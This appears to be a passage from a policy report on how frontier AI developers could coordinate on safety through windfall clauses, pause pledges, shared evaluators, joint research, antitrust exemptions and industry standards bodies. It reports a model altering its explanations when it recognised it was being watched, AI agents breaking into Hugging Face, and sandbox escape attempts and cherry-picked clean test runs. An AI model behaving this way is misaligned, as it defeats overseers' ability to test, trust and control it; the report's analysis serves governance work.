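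Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study this by adding the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which enmity, e, measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. The winner now gives away a share τ of the prize. The losers mind this less than seeing the winner keep it, so there is less reason to cut corners in order to win. How much less depends on what the companies think of the causes that get the money. Let d be how bad they consider giving away the whole prize, where 0 is as good as keeping it and 1 is as bad as a disaster. The companies then behave as if their enmity were

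e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

For two companies that know each other's capability, with μ = 2, e = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the model's formulas give a 23% risk of disaster without a clause. If both pledge half the prize, their effective enmity falls to 0.29 and the risk to 14%. If they pledge all of it, winning is worth no more than losing, so the risk is zero. The full pledge also raises each company's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.70, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything. Both would accept the full pledge as long as d is no higher than about 0.4.

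Companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With four companies and e = 1, the risk without a clause is 61%, and the companies would rather pledge everything than have no clause, even if d were 0.9.

In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, as in an assurance contract. Bova and colleagues also find that companies usually would not want to leave once they learned who was ahead. The exception is a leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety anyway, which would be giving away money and getting nothing in return. Other leaders would prefer a weaker clause but would keep the original rather than have none.

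This applies only until one company wins. After that, the winner has a working system and no rival to reassure, so paying doesn't make it any safer. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that such a company might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Putting companies' shares in an independent trust in advance would help, because the trust would already own part of the winner, though a company that could defy the courts could probably defy its shareholders too.

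### Pledges to pause and slow down

Developers have made conditional promises about their own conduct, though less formal ones than these contracts. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it not to release a model it judged too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

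A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful rival. But under the new condition, the promise lapses in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. In the race model, too, the leader becomes less cautious as its lead shrinks.

Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineering blog Tech Trenches. The blogger, a software engineer, objected in June that the company would never have to keep the pledge, because one rival would always refuse. A commitment that requires everyone to join has this weakness when no organiser pays those who agreed if someone else refuses.

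On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). First, every frontier developer would permanently admit independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards that limit unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

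Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had agreed to let others monitor it but not to slow down, a step that still depended on others. That was accurate in September. But a developer can't make its restraint depend on a rival's without knowing what the rival is doing, so evaluators are a sensible place to start.

OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day that "we will do the same" on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only that Amodei was right. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), which reproduced these posts, also reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. A pledge that required every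 large American developer to join would therefore already have failed.

### What the companies have carried out

Both companies have since given outside evaluators access, on different terms. Anthropic's arrangement is with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described the terms on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The publication terms in the OpenAI column are from its agreement with Apollo Research.

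| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | six METR employees | four organisations, including six people from Apollo for four months |
| Access | company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for its own risk assessors | some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Limits | no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | facts learned from staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publication |
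| Control over publication | no veto, but it can require narrowly defined redactions | it can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that its agreements with them don't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the company accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the arrangement is a pilot for something stronger, and OpenAI has said longer engagements will follow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he finds that Anthropic hasn't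 fully kept its promise either, because it also has intellectual property to protect.

Anthropic does come closer. But METR is the only organisation with this level of access, and evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Within days, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened. Public attention may have helped, although the reports don't establish why.

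At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve its successors. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. The difference fits the theory, because Anthropic's own wait slows only Anthropic, whereas a law would make its competitors wait too.

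In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that such steps can spread without a formal agreement. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Altman's reply in September is some evidence for this. But a competitor can copy the announcement more easily than the practice, and the terms of OpenAI's agreements suggest this is partly what happened.

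### Making a promise verifiable and costly to break

It is easy to check whether a company has paid. An organiser can ask the four developers to put their pledges in a bank account before the programme begins and return the money if the contract fails. If the developers pay in stages, each could leave a deposit that it forfeits if it stops paying. The deposit has to exceed what the developer would save by dropping out while the others continued, which is $24m for A, $156m for B, about $77m for C and about $10m for D. B would need a deposit more than six times as large as A's, even though its pledge is half the size, because B gets much less useful research in return for its own money.

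A promise to slow down is harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin training. During the 14-day wait after training, the company may still use the new model for safety and security research, and it decides what counts as that research. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know when training finished, what the model was used for during the wait and who approved those uses.

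Evaluators inside the company could find this out. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that voluntary standards would work better with the verification that permanent evaluators provide. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if their contracts allowed it, METR could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise, without sharing technical details. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion in October would have barred evaluators working inside one company from working at another at the same time.

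Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they check. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own criteria for judging frontier models include financial and operational independence, along with expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. But companies still choose their evaluators. METR has some protection because it can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. That makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing finding by claiming it is confidential.

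Even a promise that outsiders can check does little if breaking it has no consequences. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to defining its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. When it released an ASL-3 model in May 2025, it had not met this commitment in its original form, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, although these were less detailed than what it had first promised. A company may have good reasons to revise a policy as it learns more, but rivals can't rely on a promise that the company can change on its own.

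A company takes a larger risk when it makes a statement to investors. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October said it had recently delayed training a new base model for more than a month. Tech Trenches, which otherwise scorns the delay, believes Anthropic really did delay something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But the filing described a past decision and did not bind the company to delay again. A contract with rivals could require each member to give notice before resuming training and to forfeit a deposit for starting early, but the developers would first need to know that competition law allowed them to sign it.

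## Joint safety research and the limits set by competition law

Developers can share the cost of alignment work without paying each other. One can publish a method, another can lend computing power, and a third can test its rivals' models. This keeps them from repeating each other's work, but it may reveal commercial secrets, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

### Sharing work instead of money

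Suppose the four developers each need the same four sets of test questions, and each set costs $8m to write. Working separately, each would spend $32m. If each writes one set and shares it with the others, each spends $8m and still has all four. As under the rule of equal shares, the burden is heaviest for the smallest company. The $8m is 0.8% of D's revenue but only about 0.01% of A's, so A could reasonably write D's set as well.

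*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways developers can work together directly. They differ in their savings and in what each developer has to share with the others.

| What developers share | What it saves | What rivals learn | Who can free ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | repeating the research | how the method works, including any commercial use | anyone who reads the paper |
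| Test sets and safety data | writing and checking the same material | which failures the company worries about | a member that supplies poor material |
| Tests of each other's models | some of the cost of hiring outside testers | weaknesses, and release plans if the model is unreleased | a company that submits models but does little testing |
| Reports of vulnerabilities and incidents | finding the same flaw twice | the company's own failures | a company that listens but never reports |
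| Computing power | buying capacity that another member has idle | possibly the borrower's code and data | a borrower that uses it for product work |
| Staff | training the same specialists | know-how that people take home with them | a company that borrows experts and lends none |

Safety data is close to a public good, since copying a file costs almost nothing. But a developer can ruin a test set by carelessly training its model on the questions. The model may then answer them well and still fail on similar ones, which makes its score unreliable. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing part of the set and leaving the rest with an independent tester. Records of real misuse need more care, because they may contain customers' conversations or instructions for making a weapon.

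A closed exchange limits free riding because members can withhold new material from a company that contributes nothing. But this can leave the excluded company's models less safe, as can sharing research only among those who pay for it.

Loans of computing power and staff are hard to value. A developer that lends idle chips gives up little, but it may want credit at the price it charges customers. A fair exchange would value the loan at what the lender gives up, which could be close to the full price when customers want more computing than the lender has.

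### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models declined less often but made more mistakes.

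Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as planning an attack. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The results are not a ranking, because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them.

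The exercise required little access. Each company let the other use its models through the normal programming interface, with some safeguards switched off, and neither handed over parameters or training data. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Companies in a commercial dispute can evidently still test each other's models, at least when those models are already on sale.

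Felstead considers the restriction of cross-tests to public models a possible shortcoming. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 95% of them were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A cross-test of public models would not have covered that model.

Testing unreleased models would be more useful than testing released ones, but it would show a rival what the next product can do and roughly when it will go on sale. An independent organisation could run one company's tests on another's model and pass on only the safety results. The companies would still share the cost of designing the tests.

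### Threat reports and the talks of September 2026

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This can save a lot of work, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. But Felstead found very few public details about how the arrangement operates. Outsiders can't tell how often members report, or whether some only read what the others send.

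Three of the members have since gone further. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Neither that article nor Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* mentions a joint test, a shared dataset or a budget. ETV Bharat reported that the three might launch a safety body by early 2027. The talks suggest that the companies are willing to cooperate, but do not yet show that they have divided any costs.

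Lehane compared the work to aviation, where competing airlines have long cooperated on safety. The comparison works well for incident reports but less well for an agreement to slow down, because airlines that tell each other what caused an engine failure don't also agree on how many flights to run.

### Research that also makes models more capable

Some alignment methods make a model more useful as well as safer, so a developer that shares them also helps its rivals improve their products. Training from human feedback is the best-known case. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Christiano and Leike, jointly published an early version of the method as safety research. Five years later, OpenAI used the method to help turn its language models into ChatGPT, and other developers now use it too.

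Suppose B discovers a method of this kind. If the other three adopt it, they prevent accidents that would have cost the four developers $160m, of which B would have lost $48m. But sharing the method would also let rivals take $70m of profit from B. B is $22m better off keeping it secret, even though the four together would gain $160m from its release. (The $70m makes no difference to the total, because what B loses its rivals gain.)

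The other developers could pay B somewhat more than $22m to publish. B could also wait a year, when the method would give it less of a commercial lead, but rivals' models would lack the protection until then. Neither solution deals with the public's interest in the pace of development, since a method that makes every model more capable may bring forward the dangers it was meant to prevent.

This problem is smaller for research that does little to improve a product, such as tests for deception, monitors that catch an agent breaking its instructions, and ways to keep a model inside its sandbox. Developers could start by sharing those. New training methods need to be judged case by case, and the company that owns a method has a reason to exaggerate both the method's commercial value and the danger of publishing it.

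### SEMATECH, a joint laboratory for chip makers

The best-known American precedent for a joint laboratory is SEMATECH, which 14 American chip makers founded in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor revenue a year, with a minimum of $1m and a cap of $15m. The Defense Department roughly matched their payments, which gave SEMATECH about $200m a year. Members also lent it many of its researchers.

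Under the same formula, A, B and C would each pay $15m and D would pay $10m. The total would be $55m, or $110m with a government match, far short of the $1bn programme. The maximum payment would have to be much higher for companies of this size, since it reduces A's contribution from $600m to $15m.

When the government matches each dollar that B pays with one of its own, B gets back 96 cents instead of 48, so it loses only 4 cents. A gets back $1.92 for each dollar it pays, so it has a reason to pay without any agreement. C and D would still lose most of what they put in.

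In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members of the SEMATECH consortium with other American chip makers. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by about 9%, or $300m a year. That fits the idea that members stopped paying separately for the same research, but fits less well with the hope that a consortium makes companies invest more in work that benefits their rivals. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on a small number of companies in a fast-changing industry.

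Getting the same results with less money is a success in chip research, but developers already spend too little on alignment, so there it would be a success only if they spent the savings on more alignment work. A joint laboratory could therefore require each member to promise to maintain its own safety budget, although such a promise is hard to check and raises legal questions.

SEMATECH's members were reluctant to share their best production processes. The consortium moved towards helping the suppliers that made equipment for all of them, which threatened no member's lead. AI developers could likewise begin with tools they all need, such as testing software and secure sandboxes.

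SEMATECH is an imperfect comparison. Chip makers wanted better production methods because these raised their profits, whereas much of the benefit of alignment goes to the public. SEMATECH's members also shared foreign competitors and wanted to move faster. An AI consortium might conclude that its members should slow down, and competition law would then become a serious obstacle.

### What American and European law allow

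Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American rule on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually treat bare agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can bring cases.

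Safety may not count as a benefit that can justify restraining competition. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court said that companies can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who cited this case and doubted that agencies may weigh other kinds of benefit against harm to competition.

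European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts joint research between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, if they meet certain other conditions. It doesn't protect agreements that fix prices or limit output.

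If the four developers made up the whole market, C and D could use the automatic exemption, since their combined share is 10%. B has 30%, so any group that included A or B would have to assess for itself whether it met the treaty's general conditions.

The four examples below are ordered from probably lawful to probably unlawful. In each one, no law requires the agreement. The details of a real contract could change whether it is lawful.

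| Agreement | Probable status | Main reason | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared test set | lawful | members exchange technical material and still decide alone what to sell | sharing prices or release dates with it |
| A joint laboratory | lawful if its rules are narrow | joint research can produce results that members would not reach alone | a promise to stop competing research |
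| A common minimum safety spend | uncertain | prices and output stay free, but members fix part of one another's costs | an agreement to recover the money through higher prices |
| An agreed delay | unlawful | members limit what they offer customers | penalties for releasing a model early |

The minimum spend is the hardest to classify. If each company had to spend at least $50m, that would be 5% of D's revenue but less than 0.1% of A's, so D could complain that its larger rivals had designed the rule to drive it out. A minimum of 1% of revenue would be easier to defend. But Felstead warns that if the companies also agreed not to undercut each other so that they could afford the spending, a court might treat the agreement as price fixing, whatever they did with the money.

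Even a lawful joint laboratory can raise competition concerns if its members discuss the date of their next release or how much they plan to spend on training. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define the project narrowly, restrict sensitive information and keep making their own business decisions.

### Protection for registered research ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives American joint research some protection. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when companies argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back technology. The act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason.

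Members can get further protection by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC. Companies that lose an antitrust case normally owe three times the damage they caused, but members who have notified both agencies owe only the actual damage. If they win, they may be able to recover their legal fees.

The act covers experiments, prototype tests, and the exchange and analysis of research information, which is broad enough to include a joint laboratory or a shared test set. But the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to companies making or carrying out a contract, so informal cooperation may fall outside it. The act also excludes agreements to divide markets or restrict the sale of members' products, as well as exchanges of price and cost information that the research doesn't reasonably require.

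Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, concludes that an agreed pause in development may not qualify, and suggests that Congress could amend the act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

### Four ways to pause

The legal risks of the assurance contracts in the previous section would depend on what the companies promised. A contract to fund research if everyone signs is a joint research agreement, while a contract to stop training on the same condition would be written evidence of an agreement to limit output.

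In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause, in which developers stop work on similar models after one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses the legal risk of each version.

- **Voluntary pause:** Each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern, because the Sherman Act requires an agreement.
- **Pausing agreement:** The companies sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails. A court could treat this as an illegal limit on output.
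- **Shared auditor:** Each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure anywhere. This may still work as a coordinated limit, although independent tests with fixed criteria could help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- **Legal requirement:** A government orders the pause. Companies that obey don't break antitrust law.

Anthropic's six-week delay looks like the first version because it didn't depend on what rivals did. A pledge to slow down only if others do the same is closer to the second once the others accept it. If Anthropic and OpenAI each learned from METR whether the other had kept a promise to pause, the arrangement could start to resemble the third.

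Subscribers are already testing in court how far competition law lets AI companies coordinate. On 18 September 2026, customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three companies supported it, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

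Those public statements seem to be weak evidence of a binding deal. Altman's promise to admit evaluators, for instance, doesn't limit output. Private messages, if they exist, could strengthen the case. But the suit came six days after the essay, so even public talk of a joint slowdown can bring legal costs.

### Guidance or an exemption

From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies generally did not challenge a collaboration if its members' combined market share was 20% or less, or, for joint research, if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for the project. Neither test would have helped most frontier developers, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies judged larger projects. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted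 against the withdrawal, so Felstead sees some chance of a replacement.

Ferguson is much less open to an exemption from antitrust law. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, in remarks that Mondaq reproduced. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, also suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work, but he offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. On 17 September, he said none had asked for a meeting. His department was considering whether to update a 2014 cybersecurity statement that generally allows companies to exchange technical information about attacks.

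Updated guidance of this kind would help with vulnerability reports and shared defences, but less with coordinating the pace of development. It also couldn't stop private lawsuits, although courts may find it persuasive.

A developer can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026. In August, it withdrew one it had given to Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter therefore gives a developer some reassurance, but the department may later withdraw it.

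By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei had asked for a narrower waiver for certain conversations about safety.

The main bill before Congress is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. Its sponsors present it mainly as a way to share information about foreign adversaries that steal, copy or weaponize American models. Companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice before acting together and prove that they qualified. Price fixing and market division would remain illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

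According to PolicyRisk's tracker summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill would also allow limited delays or restrictions that address defined security risks. Courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made those risks worse. The bill goes further than allowing information sharing, but it may not cover much alignment work. A model that deceives its testers is a safety problem even if no foreign power is involved, and developers would need to show that the problem fell within the bill's definitions before agreeing on a delay.

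In mid-September, Kitson relayed a report that the proposal had gone into a defence bill, but thought Congress was unlikely to adopt AI rules by the end of the year. Developers planning joint work can't yet rely on the exemption.

### Safety as cover for a cartel

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of joint research by competitors. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution control to delay the equipment it was meant to produce. The companies settled without admitting guilt. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The Commission accepted some of their technical cooperation, such as a common design for a tank's filler neck.

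AI developers say they want to cooperate to do more for safety, whereas the carmakers agreed to do less. But a slowdown could also save A and B billions of dollars in computing while preventing C from catching up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Some smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

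The opposing argument is that fear of legal action blocks useful work even when the companies would win in court. Felstead points out that an investigation is expensive and can damage a company's reputation, and suggests that fear of one may explain why the 2025 cross-test used only public models. Just Security argues that developers need to be able to cooperate at short notice because AI changes quickly. A company that has found a dangerous flaw can't wait months for a lawyer's opinion before warning its rivals.

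There is little direct evidence that this fear has blocked much research, though nobody can count the projects that lawyers stopped before they began. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption, and the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information about threats. Lehane said collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption. The lack of requests to meet Woodward could mean that developers had few practical questions, or that they preferred not to draw attention to their plans.

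Most of the unnamed antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Guidance without an exemption seems right for shared tests, joint research and vulnerability reports, where the law is already fairly favourable and the main problem is uncertainty. The agencies could publish examples of what they would allow and answer requests for guidance within weeks.

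An agreed delay needs more than guidance, because customers could still sue and the companies would be deciding for themselves when competition had become too dangerous. It would be safer for a government to set the conditions for a delay and apply them to every developer, including those that would not have agreed to one.

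## Common standards and an industry-funded standards body

A joint laboratory can divide the cost of research, but each developer still has to test, secure and monitor its own models. A common standard applies the same rules for that work to every participant, so a careful company loses less business to a careless one.

### How a standard makes caution cheaper

Suppose B is considering a month of extra tests before it releases a new model. The tests cost $20m, and the delay reduces B's profit by $200m. A, C and D gain $150m of this because some of B's customers buy from them instead. The other $50m is lost because some customers buy nothing that month. If B is the only developer to run the tests, its total cost is therefore $220m. If a standard makes all four developers run them, customers have little reason to switch, and B's cost falls to about $70m.

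The standard doesn't make the tests cheaper or shorten the wait for customers. It removes only the $150m that B would lose to its rivals by testing alone, which was never a cost to the industry as a whole. If B expects the tests to save it $100m in repairs and lawsuits, it won't test alone, but it will gain $30m under a rule that applies to everyone.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument in a late 2026 blog post. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they said common standards would keep developers that put safety first from falling behind their competitors. They also acknowledged that OpenAI's pause in September had weakened its competitive position.

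A standard can still burden some companies more than others. The smallest companies spend the largest share of their revenue on the same test, and a month's delay before every release affects a company that releases four models a year more than one that releases a single model.

### From a promise to a penalty

A standard equalises costs only if companies follow it. To enforce a promise that AI agents won't break into other people's computers, for example, a standards body needs a measurable requirement, a test, an audit and a sanction, and companies can find ways around each.

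If a company only makes a promise, it can decide for itself what the promise means. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained that these were non-binding and covered only future models more advanced than those already available. A company could therefore meet the commitments without changing the products it was already selling.

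A standard might require that a model never try to escape in 1,000 trials inside a sandbox with known weaknesses. If a model passes all 1,000, testers can be 95% confident only that it tries to escape in fewer than about 0.3% of tasks. At that rate, a model that performs a million similar tasks a day could try 3,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an attempt. Developers have a reason to argue for fewer and easier trials, because their models are more likely to pass them.

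Companies also disagree about what to measure. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to help decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. It takes little compute to calculate, but the result depends on the text. A developer could avoid the stronger safeguards by choosing text that its model predicts badly, so an independent body would have to choose the text.

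Competitors also need to know what the requirements are. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration completed a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House Silent on Public Release of Its AI Framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. Companies the government hadn't briefed might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms.

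A developer can evade a test by repeating it and reporting only a clean run, meaning one with no escape attempts. If its model tries to escape in 0.2% of trials, a run of 1,000 trials has about a 14% chance of being clean. With ten runs, the chance of at least one clean result is about 77%. A standards body can prevent this by making developers register every run before it starts.

The model may also behave differently when tested. In one of OpenAI's studies of whether GPT-6 Astra could evade oversight, the model recognised that someone was watching it and changed its explanations to suit the study, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. On OpenAI's internal benchmark for computer use, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% with Astra. This large improvement is harder to interpret if a model can tell when it is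 being tested.

An audit checks whether a company did what it reported. Its value depends on what auditors can see and what they compare it with. A procedural audit checks only whether the company followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass more easily than one with a demanding plan.

Finally, a sanction has to cost more than the company expects to gain by cheating:

minimum fine = gain from breaking the rule / chance that auditors detect it

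If skipping a test saves $20m and auditors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed $80m to deter developers from skipping it. The fine must be higher if an early release also brings in customers. An $80m fine would take 8% of D's revenue but only 0.13% of A's, so the body may also need the power to stop a release.

### How FINRA, NERC and INPO raise money and enforce their rules

A self-regulatory organisation sets and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, often under government supervision. Three American examples show how such a body can raise money and why members stay even when they dislike a rule.

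The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees about 3,300 brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It spends well over $1bn a year. Firms pay a charge on their revenue, a charge for each registered employee and fees for particular services. They also pay a fee on sales of shares, which they usually pass on to customers. In 2024 this fee was $0.000166 a share, capped at $8.30 per trade.

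The charge on revenue works like an income tax, with a separate rate for each band. These were the rates in 2021, before FINRA began raising its charges:

| Part of the firm's annual revenue | Charge |
|---|---|
| First $1m | $1,200 |
| $1m to $25m | 0.1215% |
| $25m to $50m | 0.2599% |
| $50m to $100m | 0.0518% |
| $100m to $5bn | 0.0365% |
| $5bn to $25bn | 0.0397% |
| Above $25bn | 0.0855% |

At the same rates, A would pay about $39.8m a year, B $14.1m, C $3.5m and D $0.45m. The total is about $58m, or 0.06% of their revenue. That is far too little for the $1bn research programme but might be enough for a small standards body. Thomas (2026) puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1m a year in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, so $58m could pay for about 40 engineers and leave $18m for computing and other costs.

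FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms. Federal law generally requires firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that leaves or is expelled must give up most of its business. FINRA's policy is not to rely on fines for its ordinary budget, which reduces the temptation to punish firms for money.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes rules to prevent blackouts. It began in 1968 as a voluntary council. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and investigators found that companies had violated several of NERC's voluntary rules. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such rules compulsory, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

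NERC divides its costs according to how much electricity each part of the system uses:

charge = NERC's assessment × own electricity use / electricity use of the whole system

NERC charges utilities in proportion to the electricity they supply. Its budget for 2024 was about $114m. Spread over roughly 4.6 billion megawatt-hours, this comes to about 25 cents a year for a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours, although NERC's regional organisations add their own charges. NERC's rules apply to any company that owns or operates an important part of the grid, whether or not it is a member, and penalties can exceed $1m per day for each violation.

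American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its annual budget was around $100m in 2010, and its dues appear to depend mainly on how many reactors each member runs. Inspectors, some on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and score it from 1 to 5. INPO has no legal power to fine a company or close a plant, but it presents the scores to the members' chief executives in private, so each knows whose plant is doing badly.

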